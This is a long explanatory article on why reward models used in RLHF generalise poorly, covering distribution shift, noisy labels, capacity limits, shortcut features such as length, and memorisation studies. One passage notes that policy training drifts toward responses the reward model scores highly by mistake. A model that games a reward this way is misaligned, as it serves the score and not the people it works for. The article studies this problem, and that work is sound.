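# Why reward models generalise poorly: distribution shift, noisy preference labels and examples beyond the model's capacity

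## What is a reward model, and what are the three sources of its errors on new data?

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a numerical score, meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers usually build one from a language model and train it on comparisons, in which a person or an AI judge reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model into an assistant. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: developers collect feedback on a language model's outputs, fit a reward model to that feedback, and then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.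 In the last step, the language model is called the policy. When an AI judge supplies the comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

The reward model scores the text a policy writes during training, because people could not read it all. Nearly all of this text is unlabelled, so the model's errors on unlabelled text matter most. Researchers name three sources of these errors: the new data may differ from the training data, some training labels may be wrong, and some training examples may be too hard for the model to learn from.

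### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The unit of training data is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The label says which response won and nothing about by how much. To get from such labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the chance that a judge prefers one response is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

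$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives the two responses rewards of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference, called the reward margin, is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73. This implies a prediction that about 73 out of 100 judgements would favour the first response. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference. A single reward therefore means little unless it is compared with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

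Training minimises the average of $-\ln P$ over all pairs, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the labelled winner. For the pair above, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. It would be 0.69 if the model had scored the responses equally, and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Training therefore raises the labelled winner's reward relative to the other response's, but less strongly as the margin grows.

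Suppose the annotator clicked the wrong button and the label is reversed. The loss on the same two rewards rises to 1.31. The push on the margin is one minus the probability given to the labelled winner, so it rises from 0.27 to 0.73, and it now points the other way. The model already ranks this pair correctly, and the wrong label pushes the margin nearly three times as hard as the right label would have.

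The formula can also mislead when every label is honest. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of action. The first is worth 1, and evaluators always see this. The second is worth 10, but evaluators recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it to be worth 0. The first therefore wins most comparisons, although the second is worth more.

### Explicit, implicit and generative reward models

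An explicit reward model has a separate output for the reward. The language model turns the prompt and response into a vector, $h_{x,y}$, called its hidden representation, and a second vector of trainable weights, $u$, converts this into a single score, $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$ (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*). The classic RLHF procedure uses this kind of reward model. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the initial model.

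An implicit reward model needs no extra output, because its reward comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to responses:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model (normally the same model before preference training), and $\beta$ is a positive constant. A response has a high reward if training has made it more probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become twenty times as probable has a reward of 0.30, and one that has become half as probable has a reward of −0.07. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. The policy and the reward model are one network, which can still be used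 to score responses from other sources.

Such a network can judge answers better than it can write them. Razin and colleagues tested this with routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start, which are much easier to check than to find. Their implicit reward model generated no valid routes, but it distinguished valid routes from invalid ones on 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit model built on the same language model.

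Generative reward models use a language model's ability to generate text to judge responses. In the simplest form, a developer asks the model whether a response is good and takes the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward. Other versions write out a verdict on two responses, sometimes after some reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models can label response pairs for training an explicit reward model, build pairs for further preference training, or score the policy's responses directly during reinforcement learning. The survey also lists uses for reward models outside the reinforcement learning loop, such as choosing which responses to fine-tune on and ranking candidate answers before a user sees one.

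### Accuracy is relative to a test set

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct, so a model that ranks 150 of 200 pairs correctly, ties on 10 and ranks 40 wrongly has an accuracy of 77.5%. Flipping a coin would average 50%. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the two scores are, so a correct ranking by 0.01 counts as much as one by 5. A reward model generalises to the extent that it stays accurate on pairs outside its training data.

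Every such figure depends on the choice of prompts, responses and labels. If a fifth of the labels in a test set are wrong at random, a perfect reward model scores 80%. One that is right about the intended preference 90% of the time scores 74%, because it agrees with 90% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones. Label errors can also inflate the score. If the same annotators labelled the training and test pairs and made the same systematic mistakes in both, a reward model that has learned those mistakes will look better than it is. These worries are realistic, because Casper and colleagues cite three well-known RLHF projects in which agreement, among annotators or between annotators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%.

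A reward model's accuracy depends just as much on the prompts and responses in the test set. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, starting from the same six language models and using the same loss for both. The explicit models were generally more accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code.

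*Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* reports that reward models with similar performance on data like their training data can give very different rewards to a policy's outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a reward model can also have high average accuracy on held-out pairs (pairs set aside from the same dataset before training) yet fail systematically on one subgroup of prompts.

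### The three sources in plain words

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a reward model was trained on and the data it is applied to. For example, a reward model trained on everyday questions, where the longer answer was usually more helpful, may learn to reward length. If it does, it will give high scores to padded answers when it is applied to requests for a one-line command. This can happen even if all the training labels were correct and the model fitted them well. Casper and colleagues note that many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited training data. The comparisons do not determine how those functions behave on other kinds of text. According to *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a low training loss guarantees a good approximation to the true reward only where the training data are dense.

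Label noise means preference labels that contradict the preference the reward model is meant to learn. For example, an annotator comparing two summaries of a long article might miss a false statement in the smoother one and mark that summary as better. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries even with unlimited time. Annotators paid by the example also have a reason to hurry. But annotators can also disagree without either making a mistake, as when one likes brief answers and another likes thorough ones. Calling the minority's labels noise in such cases presupposes a decision about whose preference the model is supposed to learn.

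A pair is beyond a model's capacity when the label is correct but the model cannot learn to judge the pair, though a larger model can. For example, two worked solutions to a mathematics problem might match line for line until one drops a minus sign. An annotator with the answer key labels the pair correctly, but a small model may have no internal feature that tracks the algebra, in which case it can only learn some accidental difference in wording. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that such pairs are harmful, not just useless. Their experiments used DPO, so the results concern implicit reward models, and they caution against applying the principle directly to RLHF.

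In principle, the three sources of error have different remedies. Training on labelled pairs from the new kind of prompt should help with distribution shift, and correcting labels should help with noise. Neither helps much if the model is too small to rank the pair correctly. But any of the three can make the model rank a new pair wrongly, so one wrong ranking is not enough to identify the cause.

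### Where the list comes from

The abstract of *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Li, Lin and colleagues, first released in May 2025) attributes the limited generalisation of reward models trained on AI feedback to "various issues, including" distribution shift, label noise and a mismatch between overly challenging samples and model capacity. It does not claim that this list is complete. The introduction takes each item from earlier work: shift from Casper and colleagues among others, noise from studies of imperfect AI judges, and difficulty from Gao and colleagues and from older research on curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones. Li and colleagues add a training method that orders pairs from easy to hard, and the view that the three problems are intertwined.

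Distribution shift is the oldest of the three concerns in this literature. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues warned that machine learning models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on. But a reward model must also be accurate about states the agent has never visited, so that it can steer the agent towards the good ones and away from the bad ones. Leike and colleagues thought the problem more serious for the reward model than for the policy, since further training can sometimes repair a policy if the reward model is still sound. They also observed that infinite data from the right distribution, together with enough model capacity, would suffice to learn the correct reward function. Those conditions cover shift and capacity, as well as a cause that the later list omits, too little data.

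Pitis (2023), in *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models*, sorted the failures differently, into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralisation. Only misgeneralisation closely matches an item on the newer list, which is distribution shift. Ambiguity overlaps with label noise, but an ambiguous pair may have no correct label. Misspecification, as Casper and colleagues use the term, means that the model has the wrong form, for instance because one reward function cannot represent people who want different things. It differs from limited capacity because a larger network of the same form would not help.

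*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (January 2024) described two of the three sources of error, which are incorrect or ambiguous pairs in the data and poor generalisation outside the training distribution. A year later, Gao and colleagues added the third, examples beyond the model's capacity. They contrasted this with an assumption they found implicit in earlier work on data cleaning, that every correctly labelled pair is worth training on.

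### New responses and new prompts

"Distribution shift" can mean a change in the responses or a change in the prompts, and the two are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues mean the gap between a fixed training set and the responses that a policy explores during reinforcement learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference in prediction quality between the training distribution and the distribution of the optimised policy. But someone who downloads a finished reward model to rank answers about tax law, for example, may not be training a policy at all, and for them the change is in the prompts.

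A reward model takes a prompt and a response as input, so its input distribution has two factors, $P(x)$ for the prompts and $P(y \mid x)$ for the responses given a prompt. Distribution shift can change the first factor (prompt shift), the second (response shift) or both. The paraphrased and translated test sets of Razin and colleagues are close to pure response shift, since the prompts stayed the same. Their mathematics and code sets changed both prompts and responses, as new subject matter nearly always does. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, treats most of the inputs met during policy training as out of distribution, without separating the two factors. It takes reassurance from an earlier finding that reward models generalise well to annotators who took no part in the training data, but agreement with new annotators on familiar text is weak evidence that the models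 will generalise to unfamiliar text.

Training a policy tends to shift its responses towards the reward model's errors, because the policy moves towards whatever scores highly, including responses that score highly by mistake. The shift caused by users' new prompts has no such tendency, since those prompts don't depend on where the reward model is wrong.

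## How much accuracy does a reward model lose when the prompts or the responses change?

A reward model usually loses between 2 and 16 percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar prompts or responses, and it can score well below chance on tests built to mislead it. Researchers first measured these losses systematically in 2023 and 2024. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found similar losses in newer models but partly contradicted the earlier work on implicit reward models.

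### Translating the prompt, the response or both

The simplest way to separate prompt shift from response shift is to change only the prompts or only the responses. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, using an OpenAssistant reward model built on the language model DeBERTa. Each prompt was a text to summarise, and the responses were two summaries of it. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and kept the original labels. The better of two summaries should still be better after translation, so the labels should remain correct unless the translation damages a summary.

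| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2.0 points. Translating the responses lowered it by 6.6 points, about three times as much, and translating both lowered it by 7.9. Results for the three languages were within 2 points of each other.

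The last column measures how far the reward model's confidence was from its accuracy. Its confidence in a ranking is the Bradley–Terry probability of the response it scores higher. LeVine and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bands of confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and took the weighted average of the gaps. If the model was overconfident in every band, this equals average confidence minus accuracy, and average confidence was about 87% on the English pairs, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated responses. Confidence would then have fallen more with translated prompts, which reduced accuracy only a little, than with translated responses, which reduced it a lot.

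Translation gives only one size of shift, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, raising the probability step by step. Corrupting the responses again did more harm than corrupting the prompts. When the responses were mildly corrupted, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. Under heavy corruption, confidence fell as well, and calibration ended up better than on clean text. The translated pairs behaved much like pairs with 15% corruption, which is in the overconfident range, so low confidence is a poor warning sign when the text still looks plausible. The results for heavy corruption are harder to interpret because, as the paper acknowledges, the original label may no longer hold once the summaries are mostly random words.

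The same study tried to detect shifted pairs from the two rewards alone, using the energy score $-\ln(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})$, which is high when both rewards are low. Given one shifted and one unshifted pair, the score identified the shifted one 73% of the time for translated responses, 63% for translated prompts and 77% for both, compared with 50% for random guessing. The weak result for prompts is not very surprising, because Bradley–Terry training constrains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Nothing in it forces both rewards to fall when the prompt is unlike those in training.

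### Why a small loss on new prompts can mislead

LeVine and colleagues found that accuracy fell less than they expected, even with completely random prompts. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because nobody can tell whether a summary is faithful to an article without reading the article. A model that still ranks many pairs correctly must therefore be relying largely on the summaries themselves, which works as long as the better response would be better under almost any prompt.

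*RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on cases where the best response depends on the prompt. Each item has four responses in different styles, and a language model wrote a separate prompt to suit each one. In one item, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Three reward models from the Skywork series, each with 8 billion parameters, ranked between 65% and 70% of pairs correctly. These figures don't measure how far accuracy fell from a baseline, and the labels are only as good as the match between each prompt and its intended response. Still, the results suggest that prompt shift reduces accuracy only slightly mainly when the prompt has little bearing on which response is best.

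The paraphrased and translated test sets of Razin and colleagues retest response shift more directly. The average accuracy of their explicit reward models, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters, fell from 75.2% to 66.5% on these sets. This loss of 8.7 points is slightly larger than the 6.6 points in the 2023 study, even though the models are newer.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

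When people apply a reward model to their own data, the prompts and the responses usually both change, and the most common kind of experiment changes both too. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models in five settings. In three of these, they trained on one preference dataset and tested on five others. The training sets were UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged responses from several language models; HH-RLHF, in which people judged responses from Anthropic's Claude; and Chatbot Arena, in which people compared the answers of two models. They started from three language models, two with 7 billion parameters and one with 2 billion.

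Averaged over these nine combinations of model and training set, the explicit reward models scored 76.6% on held-out pairs from their own dataset and 66.3% on the other datasets, a loss of about 10 points. The implicit models fell from 76.7% to 63.5%, or about 13 points. The mean drop of 3 points and maximum of 7 in the paper's abstract measure only how much more accuracy the implicit models lost than the explicit ones.

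There is a problem with subtracting one of these accuracies from the other, which is that the test set changes too. The new test set may simply be harder, or have worse labels. The results for the explicit models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma show how much this matters:

| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
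| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

In the first row, the model trained on UltraFeedback scores nearly 20 points lower on HH-RLHF than on UltraFeedback. But even the model trained on HH-RLHF gets only 70.4% there, so about 7 of those points come from the change of test set and the other 12 from training on different data. The six off-diagonal losses, measured down each column in this way, average 10 points and range from slightly below zero to 16. On Arena, the model trained on UltraFeedback does as well as the one trained on Arena, perhaps because UltraFeedback is several times larger.

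*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the column comparison throughout. It mainly studies reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels, but for reference it also includes 8-billion-parameter models trained on the original labels of six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. When tested on a different dataset from the same group of three, these models scored on average 5.2 points below models of the same size trained on that dataset. Most of this loss comes from the helpfulness datasets, where the average works out at 8.4 points and the worst case was 13.9. The average for the harmlessness datasets was only about 2 points. The move from 2 billion parameters in 2024 to 8 billion in 2026 therefore reduced the loss on helpfulness only a little, if at all, although the datasets overlap but are not the same.

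### Covariate shift and a changed preference rule

None of this establishes that the reward models failed to understand the new text. The new datasets also came from different judges, who may have wanted different things. Labels add a third factor to the distributions of prompts and responses:

$$P(x)\; P(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; P(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses and $\ell$ is the label. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the prompts or responses change but any given pair would still get the same label. The third factor, the preference rule, can also change, for instance when the old judges liked brief answers and the new ones like thorough ones.

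Covariate shift and a change of judges limit accuracy differently. Under covariate shift, a reward model that had learned the rule perfectly would still score 100%. If the old and new judges instead disagreed on 15% of the new pairs, a model that had learned the old rule perfectly would score 85%. Raising that score would require labels from the new judges, since neither a larger network nor more data from the old judges would help.

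The *RMGAP* items count as covariate shift under this definition. Changing the prompt reverses which response is preferred, but the prompt is part of the input, and the rule that maps inputs to labels does not change.

Most cross-dataset tests change the prompts, the responses and the labelling together. Le and colleagues report that prompts average 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, while preferred responses average 389 and 56. HelpSteer3's labels are graded preferences from several annotators, Anthropic's are simple choices between two responses, and UltraFeedback's are GPT-4's ratings on several criteria. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of these differences. Comparing down the columns doesn't separate them either, because a model trained on the target dataset has learned both its style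 of text and its judges' preferences.

In their two remaining settings, Lin and colleagues tried to hold the labelling rule fixed. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same labellers had judged both sets. For response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts, generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3, and had GPT-4 label them using the original labelling procedure. In both settings, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one on the shifted pairs, but the comparison used only one base model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

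Even with the same labellers, the training data may cover only part of the rule they use to judge responses. A labeller might consistently apply a rule that favours brevity in summaries of Reddit posts and completeness in summaries of news reports. Labels on Reddit summaries alone would reflect only the preference for brevity.

### Do explicit reward models hold up better than implicit ones?

Lin and colleagues report that, in the three cross-dataset settings, the explicit reward model beat the implicit one in only 52.4% of comparisons on unshifted data, but in 95.2% on shifted data. To test whether the difference matters for training a policy, they used each kind of reward model to label a policy's own responses over two further rounds of DPO. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the policy's win rate rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels, but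 only to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

The 2025 re-test supports this for changes in wording and contradicts it for changes in subject. Razin and colleagues obtained these average accuracies after training on UltraFeedback:

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, unshifted | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

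Differences in subject matter don't fully reconcile the studies. The main tests of Lin and colleagues covered chat, question answering and summarisation, and left out mathematics and code. But they also ran their Gemma models on RewardBench, a public benchmark, and on its reasoning section the explicit model trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% against 71.7% for the implicit one. Their two kinds of model were also about equally accurate before any shift, whereas the implicit models in the table were already 10 points behind. Explicit models seem to cope better with rewording, but it seems unsettled which kind is more accurate on mathematics and code.

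Neither explicit nor implicit reward models generalised well from narrow training data. Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems, and both reached 97% accuracy on unseen mathematics pairs. On code and the UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit models averaged 50.5% and the implicit models 51.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why some extreme shifts do little harm

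In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) found that the distance between the training data and the test data is a poor guide to how much accuracy a reward model loses. They built 69 distribution shifts and tested reward models based on LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, with up to 30 billion parameters.

Most of the shifts were "extreme", with a large change of subject, difficulty, language or format. The models did surprisingly well on many of these. After training on Python programming problems, the largest model ranked 84% of pairs about US history correctly. The other shifts, called "probing", often looked smaller but tested a specific suspicion about what the model had learned. The largest model, again trained on Python problems, scored 42% on science questions whose instructions asked for a wrong answer. A model trained on US history scored 12%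 on instructions that asked for an unhelpful reply.

This happens because the training pairs fit more than one rule. In the Python data, the response that followed the instruction was also the one that looked correct and helpful, so a model could learn to prefer either quality and still match the labels. Both rules also favour the same response on ordinary history questions, so 84% accuracy there doesn't show which one the model learned. They favour different responses when the user asks for a wrong answer.

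More generally, if a model has learned a substitute for the intended rule, its accuracy on new data equals the share of new pairs on which the two rules agree, regardless of how far the new subject is from the training subject. In one extreme shift, designed as a probe, the preferred response is always the shorter of the two in the training set and always the longer in the test set. A model that has learned to pick the shorter response would go from 100% to 0% accuracy, although both sets contain ordinary instructions and answers.

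A lack of ability does not explain these failures. When Clymer and colleagues trained the model on examples from the target task (or a version of it without the misleading cues), accuracy reached 95% on the requests for wrong answers and 100% on the requests for unhelpful replies. Larger models did better on extreme shifts but on average no better on probing ones. The labels are also mostly sound. A student who reviewed samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 94% of the labels overall, but with only 61% in a dataset labelled by Reddit votes. A shift into that dataset partly changes which response counts as better, from the one that follows instructions to the one that pleases Reddit users.

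The models may instead have learned to reward probable text. Their rankings agreed with the correct labels on only 66% of the test pairs. They agreed on 70% with a simple policy that picks the response to which the untrained language model assigns a higher probability. The paper's further checks gave only weak support to this explanation.

Clymer and colleagues chose 15 of the 69 shifts for a benchmark and compared seven ways of adapting the language model to the training data. The best method took the average difference between the model's internal activations on good and bad responses, and scored new responses by how closely their activations lined up with that difference. Even this method's accuracy was near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. The 15 were picked partly because standard training failed on them, so this result is weak evidence of how often such failures occur in practice.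 The models also date from 2023, and each was trained on only a few hundred examples.

A few examples from the target task were often enough to correct the poor generalisation. In most of the cases tested, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with target examples changed the outcome completely. But the preference for shorter responses persisted even when a tenth of the training examples came from the set in which the longer response was better.

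## What does a reward model learn that does not carry over to new prompts?

A reward model learns features that accompany the preferred response in its training data, such as greater length, a compliant tone or the style of a popular language model. It also memorises many of the pairs that break these patterns. Neither helps on a new prompt where the longer or more compliant response is worse.

### How a shortcut fits the training pairs

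Length is the best-known example. People usually prefer detailed and comprehensive answers, which are longer, so *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) counts length among the inevitable biases in preference data.

Suppose the longer response wins in 80% of the training pairs. A model that only measures length can score every longer response 1.39 higher, which corresponds to an 80% probability that it is preferred under the Bradley–Terry model. Its average loss is then 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores all responses equally. To reduce the loss further, the model has to fit the pairs in which the shorter response won. It can learn why those responses were better or memorise the pairs, and the training loss falls either way. If it memorises them, its accuracy will still be about 80% on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but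 50% on prompts where length has no bearing on quality.

### Comparing models that saw a pair with models that did not

Memorising a pair leaves a measurable trace, because the model judges that pair better than it would have without training on it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this trace for every pair in two datasets. Their measure is called counterfactual memorisation (CM). It is the probability of judging a pair correctly when it was in the training data, minus the probability when it was held out:

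$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{held out}\big]$$

The averages are over many models trained on different subsets of the data. If the models that trained on a pair give the labelled winner an average probability of 0.95, and the others give it 0.55, the pair's counterfactual memorisation is 0.40. Counterfactual memorisation is zero whether both averages are 0.9 or both are 0.2, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

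For each dataset, 25 reward models were trained on 25 overlapping subsets. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was held out of the other 5. Each subset contained either all of a user's pairs or none of them, because a model could otherwise learn a user's tastes from one conversation and apply them to a held-out one.

The first dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users in 38 countries. In the first turn of a conversation, users rated responses from a pool of 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The second, which the paper calls COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States. These users picked the best of four responses, all from the same model.

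Every reward model started from the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Verhoeven and colleagues trained only a set of added weights, about 2% of the total, which usually causes less memorisation than training the whole network. But they also made three passes over the data. Accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after the first pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, and was down to 63% and 69% after the third. The models therefore memorised more than they would have if training had stopped after one pass.

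To find out which pairs the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response by 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it refused the request. They then trained a small network to predict each pair's two probabilities from these features and from what the datasets record about users and responses. The table gives the average size of each feature group's contribution to the predictions.

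| Feature group | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | COMMUNITY, in training | COMMUNITY, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in users' preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which language model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| User's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

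### Memorisation goes to the easy pairs

The larger the gap between users' ratings of two responses, the more accurate the reward models were on that pair after training on it. On held-out pairs in PRISM, the gap made almost no difference except at its extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. They think an ideal reward model would apply general rules to the obvious pairs and save memorisation for close or controversial ones. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't encourage this, because it keeps falling as the reward margin on an easy pair widens, even when the ranking is already right.

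This result has two other possible explanations. The loss for the PRISM models included a term for the users' rating gap. Llama 2's developers had found that such a term helped on clearly separated pairs and hurt on similar ones, so it may account for some of the extra fit on easy pairs. The COMMUNITY loss had no such term, but the size of the preference had to be estimated from cases where several users judged responses to the same prompt. If users disagree about an identical pair, no model can give both labels a high probability, so it must fit such pairs worse. The finding would be more convincing if it held for close pairs with consistent labels.

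### Reward models recognise who wrote a response

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which of the 21 language models had written each response. The reward models were not given this information, so they must have inferred it from style. They learned which writers people tend to like, and their ranking of the 21 had a rank correlation of between 0.81 and 0.85 with the users' own. They also memorised exceptions to this ranking. When a usually popular writer lost a comparison, the reward models did much worse on the pair if it was held out, but only moderately worse if they had trained on it.

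Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as an artefact of how the dataset was built. That is debatable, since some language models do write better answers than others, so recognising their style helps predict which answer is better as long as the same models supply the responses. It stops helping in reinforcement learning, where a single policy writes all the responses and the reward model has to distinguish that policy's good answers from its bad ones.

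COMMUNITY has only one writer, and its users made the second-largest contribution to memorisation. Most of that contribution came from people with no more than a secondary education, whose held-out pairs the models judged much less accurately. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in English proficiency or choice of topics, but almost everyone in the group had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. They concluded that the models had memorised a trace of the recruitment process. But education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely here, so the data can't separate their effects. The result would also appear if these users' choices were harder to predict from other people's.

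### On unseen pairs, the models fall back on length and compliance

In both datasets, length and complexity contributed about twice as much to the predictions for held-out pairs as to those for training pairs. The models judged unseen pairs well when people had preferred the longer or more complex response, and badly when people had preferred the shorter or simpler one. Training on a pair that the models had misjudged in this way corrected the error for that pair but didn't remove their general preference for longer or more complex responses. Similarly, the models did better on pairs in which people had preferred a response that complied with the user's request than on pairs in which they had preferred a refusal. In PRISM, the models also had to memorise cases in which people preferred a response with a disclaimer.

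A second analysis used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal representations into a few features that people can interpret. In PRISM, when models judged a pair correctly only after training on it, the preferred response tended to be brief, sometimes a single word. When they judged a pair correctly whether or not they had trained on it, the preferred response tended to be long, neutral and compliant. COMMUNITY showed no such clear division, perhaps because responses from a single writer differ less.

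Verhoeven and colleagues note that their held-out probabilities are noisy because they held out each pair only five times. They add that holding out whole users could mix up differences between people with differences between pairs, although scores varied much more within users than between them. They also note that their results are associations, which don't establish that length or compliance causes the reward models' errors. To check whether model size mattered, they repeated the PRISM experiment with a larger, 3-billion-parameter model and fewer subsets. The scores correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the same feature groups mattered most. The researchers don't extend their conclusions to models above 10 billion parameters.

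### The part of a reward that ignores the prompt

A reward model can detect a response's length and its writer's style without using the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that ordinary training does little to make the model use the prompt. Each pair of responses usually appears in the training data with only one prompt, so the model can widen the margin between their scores by learning features of the responses alone. This lowers the loss just as learning how the responses relate to the prompt would.

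Mao and colleagues looked for this in QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model. They took pairs from two of its training datasets, replaced the prompts with others chosen at random, and recomputed the margins, which stayed centred on their original values. LeVine and colleagues similarly found that random prompts reduced accuracy less than expected. But a random prompt usually makes both responses irrelevant, and it isn't obvious what the margin between them should then be. A prompt that reverses which response is better gives a clearer test.

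Suppose a reward model scores two answers about vaccines, a 200-word explanation of the immune response and a single accurate sentence. The long answer is better for the prompt "Explain in detail how vaccines work", and the short one is better for "How do vaccines work? Answer in one sentence". The model scores the long answer higher by 3 on the first prompt and by 1 on the second. It ranks the answers correctly on the first prompt, with a loss of only 0.05, but incorrectly on the second, where it gives the long answer a 73% chance of being preferred.

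Mao and colleagues split such a margin into two parts:

$$\Delta r(x, y_1, y_2) = \Delta r_{\text{related}}(x, y_1, y_2) + \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1, y_2)$$

The prompt-free part reflects which response the model would prefer if the prompt were unknown. The prompt-related part is what the prompt adds. To fix the split, they require that the prompt-related part favour neither response on average over the prompts that could have led to this pair:

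$$\mathbb{E}_{x \mid y_1, y_2}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x, y_1, y_2) - \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1, y_2)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the two vaccine prompts are equally likely, the prompt-free part is 2, because $\sigma(3-2)$ and $\sigma(1-2)$ average exactly one half. The prompt-related part is then +1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second. The request for one sentence therefore did shift the reward in the right direction, but a general preference for the longer answer outweighs it. Training on the first prompt alone would do little to correct this, because the loss there is already close to zero.

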